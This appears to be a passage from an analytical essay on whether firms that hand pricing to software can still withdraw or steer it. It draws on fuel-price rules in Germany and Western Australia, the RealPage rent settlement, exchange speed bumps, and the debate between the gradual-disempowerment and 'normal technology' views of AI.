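| Advertising cuts, 2017 | Wasted spending and offensive websites | Staff chose the websites, while software could still bid | Both companies reported no visible harm |

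## Finding out whether rivals could withdraw together

If her rivals withdrew too, the kettle shop's owner would avoid the £70,000 competitive penalty and lose only the £30,000 forgone benefit. Joint withdrawal would help either of Wilson's identical airlines much less, because most of their withdrawal cost was forgone benefit. An assessor who finds a large competitive penalty would next ask whether anything could make the firm's rivals withdraw at the same time.

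### Why rivals can't simply agree

If the kettle shops agreed to set prices by hand, competition law might forbid the agreement because they are competitors, even if each shop still chose its own prices. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics stopped members from competing on price for a job. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh that argument because the law assumes that competition is good for the public. A court might also refuse to weigh the argument that hand pricing is fairer to shoppers. But US firms can generally lobby together for a law that binds them all.

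Each shop would also gain by breaking the agreement. In the arms-race version of the example, a shop earns £500,000 when all the shops use software and £520,000 when none do. Suppose a shop that secretly kept its program while the others priced by hand would earn £600,000. It would gain £80,000 by cheating, but if every shop cheated, each would earn £500,000 again.

A rule with a penalty can change this. If *G* is the yearly gain from cheating, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of being caught in a year, obeying pays when

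*pF* > *G*.

With a fine of £400,000, the regulator would have to catch more than one cheat in five. If it caught only one in twenty, the fine would have to exceed £1.6 million, which might be more than a small shop could pay.

### Limits on when fuel prices may rise

Petrol stations provide the best evidence on joint limits, because several governments have restricted how often every station may change its prices. In 2011 Austria limited stations to one price rise a day. Germany adopted a similar rule on 1 April 2026, after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices. Stations there may raise a price only at noon but may cut it at any time. The law also binds companies that set prices on a station's behalf, and an illegal rise can bring a fine of up to €100,000.

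German stations had been changing their prices more than 20 times a day. The government's first evaluation found that this had fallen to six or seven, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. Stations can keep their pricing software under the rule, but with fewer changes, people could more easily take over its work. Suppose a chain has 2,000 stations and its clerks work seven hours a day, taking one minute for each change. The chain would need about 95 clerks at 20 changes a day, and about 31 at six or seven.

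The rule does not seem to have made petrol cheaper. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule began. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The increase reached about 8 cents in the first week, which included Easter, and then settled just below 6. Margins rose most at small and independent brands, and about 0.8 cents less at the largest chains. Diesel margins moved too erratically to show any clear effect.

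The rule took effect at every station on the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison. They had to assume that margins would have stayed on their earlier path without the rule, which is a strong assumption in the middle of an oil crisis. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* used a different statistical method and reached much the same result, with petrol up by nearly 5 cents and no discernible effect on diesel.

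A limit on price rises can push prices up because it makes cuts harder to reverse. A station that cuts its price at three in the afternoon can't raise it again until noon the next day, so it has reason to start high and come down slowly. Haucap, one of Jung's co-authors, said in a statement to the German parliament that an afternoon cut also lowers the station's margin overnight, and he thought moving the permitted rise to the evening was worth considering. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that such a rule need not lower prices and may raise them, although it can still benefit consumers.

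The stations may therefore have profited from giving up some speed together. A station that sells 2 million litres of petrol a year would earn an extra €100,000 if a 5-cent increase lasted and its sales held up. The noon rule left the pricing software running and gave every station the same moment to raise its price. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier German evidence that the software raised margins, which implies that removing it should lower them.

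Research on Austria is harder to interpret. *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act* (Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert, 2021) combined data from other countries to estimate what Austrian prices would have been without the rule. It found petrol 23.4% and diesel 6.6% cheaper than these estimates immediately after the rule began. The petrol figure is suspiciously large, because it would be about 33 cents on a litre costing €1.40, and a station's whole margin is usually much smaller. Jung and colleagues cite the journal version of the same study as evidence of no clear effect on average prices.

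Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, also found that Austrian petrol prices fell at first, but that later transparency measures reversed the fall and raised prices. Germany's rule also lacks a feature of the Austrian system, in which price-comparison apps show only the cheapest half of stations, giving each station a reason to undercut its neighbours. The Austrian results therefore can't be credited to the limit on price rises alone.

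In September, Germany's upper house considered abolishing the noon rule, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). The rule was still in force on 2 December, when the cabinet approved a temporary ceiling on fuel prices, to begin in January 2027 if parliament agrees. The ceiling would allow a fixed margin above wholesale prices, 15.3 cents a litre for standard petrol, according to Bukold's *Kabinettsbeschluss* (2026). Bukold, an energy consultant, expects stations to respond by cutting their prices more slowly after noon.

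### Western Australia's 24-hour prices

Western Australia went further in January 2001 with a scheme called FuelWatch, which removes almost all the advantage of setting prices quickly. By 2 pm each day, a retailer must report the price it will charge from 6 am the next day. It must then keep that price for 24 hours, so a program can't change prices more often than a clerk can. According to Consumer Protection WA's *FuelWatch and fuel prices*, the scheme now covers every fuel retailer in the state, and those who break the rules risk fines or prosecution.

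Economists argued for years about what this did to prices. The national competition regulator found that Perth's margins, relative to those in other cities, fell by 1.9 cents a litre after the scheme began, a large change when petrol sold for only about 5 cents above wholesale. Critics attributed the fall to the supermarket chain Coles, which had started selling petrol in Perth. Informed Sources, the company that shared prices among Australian retailers, claimed that FuelWatch had raised prices by 1 to 1.5 cents. Parliament of Australia's *FuelWatch in Western Australia* (2008) concluded that the statistical studies were inconclusive but that a modest reduction was likely.

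Retailers later found a way to coordinate under the rule. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) studied 15 years of prices at every station in Perth. Over about three years, the dominant firms used experiments and price leadership to establish a pattern the others could follow. Margins rose by around 50%, according to the University of Melbourne's *Study shows “tacit collusion” between retailers inflates the price of petrol*. In *Impact of Post and Hold Regulation on Retail Petroleum Prices*, Adams (2025) used the same data and concluded that margins from 2009 to 2012 were too high to have arisen without collusion.

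Perth's daily limit on price changes may have helped its retailers coordinate. Melbourne's retailers could change prices at any hour, and they took about five years to settle on a new pattern because smaller firms kept holding out for the right to raise their prices a few hours after the leaders. Perth's retailers had no such timing to negotiate, Byrne told a workshop reported in UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. He also said that staff, not automated systems, had made the pricing decisions in Melbourne. Returning pricing decisions to people throughout a market therefore doesn't guarantee that customers will pay less.

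Perth's drivers may still be better off than others. Retail margins in Brisbane, which had no such rule, were almost three times as high as Perth's in 2024, according to NRMA's *Longer petrol price cycles are punishing motorists*. The cities differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of FuelWatch. Victoria adopted a looser version on 10 March 2026. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Fair Fuel Plan introduces daily price caps* (2026) explains that retailers there must announce the next day's maximum price and may charge less but not more.

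### Rent-setting software

Limits on rent-setting software restrict what information a program may use rather than how often it may act. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend a rent for each vacant flat. Landlords sent it private records of their vacancies and signed leases, including the rents tenants actually paid, and the software used these records from competing landlords to make its recommendations. Landlords could refuse a recommendation, but they could also set the software to accept many automatically.

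The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024 and later added several large landlords to the case. They alleged that competing landlords were using the same software to keep rents high. RealPage denied breaking the law. Under a settlement the two sides proposed in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data used to train RealPage's models must be at least twelve months old. The company must also remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

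In 2024, San Francisco and Philadelphia banned rent-setting software that relies on competitors' private data. Minneapolis and Jersey City followed in 2025. New York became the first state to ban it, with a law that took effect in December 2025. RealPage sued to overturn New York's law, arguing that it restricted free speech.

A landlord covered by the federal settlement can still let the software set the rent, using the landlord's own records and advertised rents. The landlord loses access to rivals' private data, much as the Australian petrol retailer did when it left Informed Sources, but RealPage's other customers lose that access too.

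In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination through pricing software cost tenants an average of $70 a month in flats where landlords used the software. If the estimate is right and the new limits end the coordination, a landlord with 1,000 such flats would lose $840,000 a year. All of that would be forgone benefit, because the landlord would lose it even though its rivals had stopped too. Landlords therefore had good reason not to propose the limits.

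How much landlords have earned since the bans is unclear. Builders completed an unusually large number of flats in many US cities in 2024 and 2025, which held rents down regardless of the software landlords used, so comparing rents before and after the bans would be misleading. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar buildings on either side of a city boundary where only one side has a ban. They would need occupancy figures as well as rents, because a landlord might earn nearly as much by charging less and filling more flats.

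### Exchanges that slow trading down

Stock exchanges can limit trading speed themselves, without a new law. The US exchange IEX sends every incoming order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 millionths of a second. Many orders on IEX have no fixed price and follow the best prices on other exchanges. When those prices move, IEX updates these orders without the delay, while a sniper's order is still in the cable. The delay is far longer than the typical winner's lead in the London races, so it protects these orders. It does less for a market maker with a fixed-price quote, because the market maker's cancellation goes through the same cable as the sniper's order.

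Budish, Cramton and Shim, who described the arms race in trading, proposed a more thorough remedy called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them all at one price, so being a millionth of a second faster would rarely matter. The market maker still offering shares at £10.01 when they were worth £10.06 would usually have time to cancel before the auction. If it didn't cancel, the snipers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards £10.06 and leave them almost no profit.

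Such a design could benefit investors, since Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. But traders can choose where to send their orders, and most trading stayed on faster venues. IEX became a full exchange in 2016 and handled about 2 to 3% of US share trading in the years that followed. The exchange now called NYSE American copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. Exchanges also sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, so the largest ones would lose revenue if speed stopped mattering.

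Taiwan's stock exchange shows that a whole market can trade in batches. For years it ran auctions every few seconds, and traders had few other places to buy the same shares. In March 2020 it switched to continuous trading, as other large exchanges already had. So a single exchange can impose a slower design on everyone who uses it, but it can also drop it later.

### Disclosure laws and limits on use

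The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that at least 30 US states had considered bills on pricing that year and that the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy on disclosure. The bills may not pass, and they differ in how they would affect a firm that delegates decisions to AI.

A disclosure rule still lets firms delegate decisions to AI. Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that set individual prices using personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A shop that displays it can run the same program at the same speed, and so can its rivals. New York's ban on rent-setting software, by contrast, limits what landlords may delegate. California took a similar approach with a law that took effect in January 2026 and forbids firms to coerce others into following a shared pricing algorithm's recommendations.

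Disclosure could still make withdrawal cheaper if customers dislike what they learn. Suppose a law made all the kettle shops label prices set by software, and the labels put some shoppers off. The owner's profit with the software might fall from £500,000 to £460,000. If she were the only one pricing by hand, those shoppers might come to her, raising her profit without the software from £400,000 to £420,000. Her withdrawal cost would then fall from £100,000 to £40,000, although no rival had stopped using software. If shoppers ignored the labels, her withdrawal cost would stay at £100,000.

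### When a joint rule holds

A regulator can enforce a joint rule only if it can observe what the rule forbids. Breaches of fuel-price rules are easy to observe. German stations have had to report their prices almost in real time since 2013, so a price rise at a forbidden hour leaves a record. Detection is almost certain, so even a modest fine can outweigh the gain. An exchange's speed bump needs no inspectors because the cable delays everyone's orders. Rent-setting rules are harder to enforce because a regulator can't tell from a $2,000 rent what data was used to set it, which helps explain why the RealPage settlement includes a monitor.

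A law requiring a person to set each price would be even harder to enforce. The kettle shop could employ a clerk to click "approve" on whatever its program suggested, and it would look to an inspector as if a person made every decision. The fuel rules avoid this problem by limiting how often prices may rise, whether a person or a program sets them. The rules therefore don't make rivals withdraw together, but they do reduce the competitive disadvantage of withdrawing.

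The rule must also leave firms few ways to obey it while defeating its purpose. German stations complied with the noon rule and still raised their margins, and Perth's retailers coordinated within a rule meant to help drivers shop around. Landlords who lose access to rivals' private data might get a similar result from advertised rents, especially if they all buy the same software. If a law allowed the kettle shop one price change a day, its program could send discount codes every five minutes instead, so a rule for shops would have to cover the full amount a customer pays, including delivery.

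Competition from firms outside a rule's reach can defeat it even if regulators enforce it perfectly. A driver in Perth can't fill up in another state, and a landlord can't move a block of flats out of San Francisco, so firms in those markets lose few customers to rivals the law doesn't cover. Share trading is at the other extreme, because traders can send an order to a faster exchange at almost no cost. American Airlines' four-fare structure of 1992 failed because no rule bound its rivals.

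Kettles are more like shares than petrol because customers can easily buy them from abroad. If Britain limited how often its shops could change their prices, a foreign seller could still reprice every few minutes and post a kettle to the same customer. The shop owner's competitive disadvantage would then depend on how many of her customers bought from such sellers. A limit that also covered every offer shown to British shoppers on the large online marketplaces would reach most of these sellers, since the marketplaces could enforce it by refusing to display a second price change on the same day.

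## Judging whether a high cost of withdrawal means lost control

An invented example shows how an assessor can combine separate findings about a firm's rights, costs, staff and rivals into one judgement. A retailer with 300 stores lets software set its prices and earns $20 million a year. It has the right to withdraw because it can end the contract at a month's notice. If every retailer withdrew, this retailer would earn $6 million a year less, which is its forgone benefit. If it gave up its software alone, it would lose another $9 million a year because its rivals still used theirs, which is its competitive penalty. Nobody on its staff has set prices for years, and rebuilding a pricing team would cost a one-off $5 million.

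| What the retailer does | Profit in the first year | Profit in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the software | $20 million | $20 million |
| Withdraws alone | Zero | $5 million |
| Withdraws along with all its rivals | $9 million | $14 million |

Suppose the retailer also has $10 million in cash and must repay $3 million of its loans each year. If it withdrew alone, it would make the first year's repayment from its cash and the later ones from profit, with $2 million a year to spare. It would survive, but its owners might not accept the fall in its value. If investors value the company at 15 times its yearly profit, it would be worth $75 million instead of $300 million. A family that owned all the shares might accept that loss, but outside shareholders would probably replace the managers first.

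If the competitive penalty doubled to $18 million, a retailer withdrawing alone would lose $9 million in the first year and $4 million in each later year. With the loan repayment, it would need $12 million in the first year and has only $10 million, so it would run out of cash within months. Joint withdrawal would still leave it with $9 million and then $14 million.

If the penalty exceeded $11 million, the retailer's later profits would no longer cover its loan repayments. That threshold is only $2 million above the original estimate, so an assessor with a $3 million margin of error couldn't say whether the retailer could afford to withdraw alone.

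### Four verdicts

The table sets out four possible verdicts. All of them assume that the firm has the right to end the delegation.

| Verdict | When it applies | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable at little cost | Withdrawing alone would cost no more than the firm's profit varies in an ordinary year | A holdout large enough to detect a loss of that size, and a drill in a busy period |
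| Revocable at a survivable cost | The loss would be larger, but the firm could pay its debts and its owners would accept what was left | The same tests, the firm's cash and debts, and the lowest profit its owners say they would accept |
| Revocable only jointly | The firm couldn't withdraw alone on acceptable terms but could if its rivals withdrew too | An estimate of profit when every firm decides by hand, and a lawful rule that regulators could enforce against all the main rivals |
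| Not revocable in practice | Joint withdrawal would also be ruinous or unacceptable, no rule could bind the rivals, or the firm would run out of money before people could do the work | Evidence that slower and partial withdrawals would fail as well |

On the original figures, the retailer can take its decisions back at a survivable cost if its owners accept $5 million a year. With the doubled penalty, it can do so only jointly with its rivals. If each of Wilson's simulated airlines starts with a profit of £5 million, the identical airlines could survive withdrawing alone, but the weaker one with the 5 pm flight could withdraw only jointly. A market maker that went back to quoting by hand would probably get the last verdict as long as traders could send their orders to a faster exchange.

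An assessor should be most cautious about reaching the last verdict, because it means that every way of withdrawing would fail. The retailer might price its fresh food by hand and leave the rest to software, or rebuild its team over three years. Managers who are content with their profits have little motive to look for such options, so an assessor shouldn't rely on their word alone.

A judgment about whether a company has lost control also goes out of date. If the retailer waited five years and the cost of a pricing team doubled to $10 million, withdrawing alone would use $8 million of its $10 million in cash in the first year. The retailer could still withdraw, but one bad Christmas might put it out of business.

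### The objection from useful tools

The retailer couldn't give up electricity either. Its tills and freezers would stop, and it would lose nearly everything even if all its rivals gave up electricity on the same day. By the standards in the table, its use of electricity is not revocable in practice. Giving up accounting software would be less drastic but still expensive. Nobody thinks that the power company or the accounting program runs the shop, so a high withdrawal cost alone doesn't show that an owner has lost control.

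The history of electricity supports the objection. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat electricity as a transformative but "normal" technology, and expect AI to be normal in the same sense. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners rearranged them around production lines. A factory built that way could hardly have gone back to steam, yet its workers had more autonomy than before. *Who's in Charge?* similarly argues that an individual's deference to an AI system is neither harmful in itself nor a sign of disempowerment.

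A retailer depends on electricity too, but electricity doesn't choose the retailer's prices. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a calculator, which does the arithmetic while a person works out which calculations are worth doing. AI systems can increasingly do both.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, makes the distinction formal. A tool does what its technology determines. A delegate chooses on someone's behalf, and its objective may differ from that person's interests. The gap between them is

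*D* = *U* − *W*,

where *U* is the value of an outcome according to the delegate's objective and *W* is its value to the person. Suppose the retailer's program aims for the highest profit this year and rates a price rise at $2 million. The owner expects the rise to drive away regular customers and thinks it would cost her $1 million in the long run. The gap is $3 million. Electricity has no objective, so there is no gap to measure.

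When one program delegates to another, the gaps between their objectives add up. If each program in a chain of five departs by $200,000 from the objective of whoever delegated to it, the last one would end up $1 million away from what the owner wants, though someone who checked any single program would find only a $200,000 gap.

The reply is stronger for some pricing programs than for others, because a program is less like an electricity supply the more its owner leaves it to decide. A program that matches the lowest local price and never goes below cost makes few choices that its owner hasn't already made. A program told to maximise profit chooses which customers pay more, which products to sell at a loss and when to start a price war.

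### Stopping a system and steering it

An owner who can't afford to stop using a program may still be able to control it by changing its goals, limits or supplier. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes an AI agent as delegated, not autonomous, as long as someone keeps the authority to revoke or override its goals. By that definition, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even if she can't do without the software because she doesn't know how to drive.

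*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an agent with no ambitions of its own is a perfect instrument for whoever decides its objective, the actions it may take and the data it relies on. In the retailer's case, an assessor would find out who can change each of these and at what cost. Suppose telling the program to value repeat custom as well as this year's profit would cost $400,000 a year, and limiting price rises on nappies and baby milk would cost $600,000. Moving to another vendor would cost $1 million once. Changing the program's goals and limits would then cost the retailer 5% of its yearly profit, while stopping altogether would cost 75%. The retailer would still control much of what the program does, even though it depends heavily on it.

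People can steer a system without approving every price. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that requiring approval for every decision usually fails, because the person starts approving decisions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They recommend methods in between, mostly from engineering and computer security. One is a circuit breaker, which halts a system when it crosses a set threshold. If either bookseller had set its program to stop after any price doubled, the book about flies would never have reached $24 million. Another is to give each program only the access it needs, so that a pricing program can't also place orders. Auditors can check a sample of past decisions, and monitoring software can call in a person when something unusual happens. JPMorgan Chase and Procter & Gamble were also steering when they restricted where their advertisements could appear.

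### When steering fails

Competition can make changing the program's goals as expensive as withdrawing it. Suppose the limit on nappies and baby milk would cost the retailer $600,000 a year if every retailer adopted it. If the retailer adopted it alone, the cost would be $6 million, because rivals would use their extra profit on those products to undercut its prices on everything else. The retailer could still afford that out of its $20 million profit, but a retailer with a profit of $4 million couldn't. In a market where firms barely cover their costs, any limit that lowers profit leads to a loss. An owner in that market may have every right to change the program's goals, but she can afford only the settings that her rivals would also choose.

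Even then, the cost may come from competition rather than the software, since shopkeepers who priced by hand also had to follow their rivals. An assessor could ask what the same limit would have cost when people set all the prices. If it would have cost $600,000 then and costs $6 million now, the owner has lost control since the software arrived. If it would have cost $6 million then too, she had already lost that choice because of competition. American Airlines' four fares are closer to the second case, because its rivals could cut their prices without software.

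A supplier can also remove controls, as Google did when it left a hard cap on click prices out of Demand Gen. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that an organisation with no control over how it uses a supplier's model may do better to limit its dependence than to refine its internal reviews. For the retailer, that could mean keeping a second vendor under contract or leaving some categories out of the program.

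The owner also can't steer the program if she doesn't know what to ask for. If she learns about her market only from the program's reports, she may set a limit that does nothing and never find out. The program would then have the kind of real authority that Park described. The owner could test her control by changing one instruction in 30 of her 300 stores. If an outside check of customers' receipts confirmed that prices there had moved as she intended, she could still steer the program.

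### Many firms losing a little control

Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of this about a single retailer and still expect people to lose control of the economy. Their argument is about the combined effect of many small changes, each of which may be sensible. They think the economy serves people partly because people deliberately influence it, for example through boycotts and strikes, but mostly because it depends on them as workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and most consumers get their money by working.

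Even if every retailer could steer its software perfectly, each owner would still set goals that make money, and what makes money depends on who has money to spend. If software replaced most workers and nobody redistributed the gains, households would have less to spend, and firms would earn more by serving other firms and their machines. Kulveit and colleagues say that this drift away from serving households can happen even while each AI system follows the goals it was given.

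Firms would also lose restraints that nobody wrote down. A store manager might refuse to triple the price of bottled water after a flood because she has to face her neighbours. A pricing program would need a rule against it, and an owner who had never employed such a manager might not think to add one.

The argument also weakens the third verdict, because joint withdrawal depends on a government willing and able to bind every firm. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of that money influencing law and public opinion. They add that the more profit a limit would cost firms, the more reason firms have to get around it, and that countries that hold back may end up with weaker economies than those that don't. A delegation that firms can revoke only by acting together today could therefore become impossible to revoke, even if nothing changes in the firm that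 uses it. Economic growth wouldn't reveal the problem, since people could get richer while their share of the decisions shrank.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out organised opposition and conflict, which have repeatedly changed how societies use technology. The record of firms that gave up algorithmic decisions partly supports him. Kemper's boycott changed the brokers' minds within days, and public anger stopped Wendy's before it had begun. But the objectors in those cases had money to withhold, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when people might not. Customers also have to notice a practice before they can object to it, and few would know that software had negotiated their supermarket's contract for tinned tomatoes.

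### Organisations that change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026 to announce a new research organisation. They agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients won't benefit much sooner if clinical trials still take years. They think institutions need serious reform to ease such bottlenecks, and that society should put much more effort into resilience, so that it can withstand AI's harms when other defences fail.

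The retailer therefore has to make many separate decisions to hand over its pricing. Someone has to clean up the sales data, rewrite the vendor's contract, retrain the store managers and decide what the program may not do. At each step, the owner, her staff or a regulator can impose a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call these points of leverage. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

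In their earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also expected the market to favour control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They pointed to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They wrote that firms commonly race to cut corners on safety, but that these races end once regulation makes firms pay for the harm they cause.

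They gave a counterexample themselves, in which TikTok pressured other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to respond. They explained the difference partly by how easily people can trace a harm to its source. A car crash has an obvious cause, while the effects of a social media feed are hard to prove. Pricing seems closer to social media in this respect, because even researchers had to infer which German petrol stations used pricing software.

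Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. This gap gives less protection to pricing than to other decisions, because a retailer can check the results of a price change within days. It may take years to learn whether opening 50 stores in a new region was a good idea, so people might keep making that decision themselves for longer.

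How much people lose by deciding for themselves also depends on how well they predict. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that trained people were already close to the limit in forecasting events such as elections, and that AI would not do meaningfully better. If the same were true of demand for kettles, people would lose little by forecasting it themselves. The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* disputes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, but says they are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

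### What would favour each side

Slow adoption can't settle the disagreement, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process. The 2026 surveys found that few firms let AI agents act without approval, which is consistent with both accounts. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI systems' share of major corporate decisions, their unsupervised spending and their share of economic output. A rise in all three would show that firms were delegating more, but not that they had lost control, since the figures could also rise if firms controlled their software well.

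The two sides differ more clearly on what happens to firms that limit their software. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right that organisations set the pace, firms should have time to add audits, spending limits and circuit breakers as they delegate, and careful firms should do at least as well as careless ones. More of their staff should move into specifying and checking what software does, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, firms should drop their limits one after another as rivals gain on them, and the cost of keeping any one limit should rise over time. Governments should also find it harder to keep joint rules in force, especially where firms that profit from delegation lobby against them.

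Researchers could test this by following several hundred retailers for five years and recording every limit on their pricing software, what it cost and why anyone removed it. Well-run retailers may choose to set more limits, so simply comparing profits would mislead. A better test would use limits that a change in the law imposed on only some retailers. If the retailers under those limits kept their market share, owners in that market could probably steer software that they couldn't afford to stop. If they lost share until the law changed back, even a large company's right to set limits would be worth little unless its rivals had to follow the same ones.
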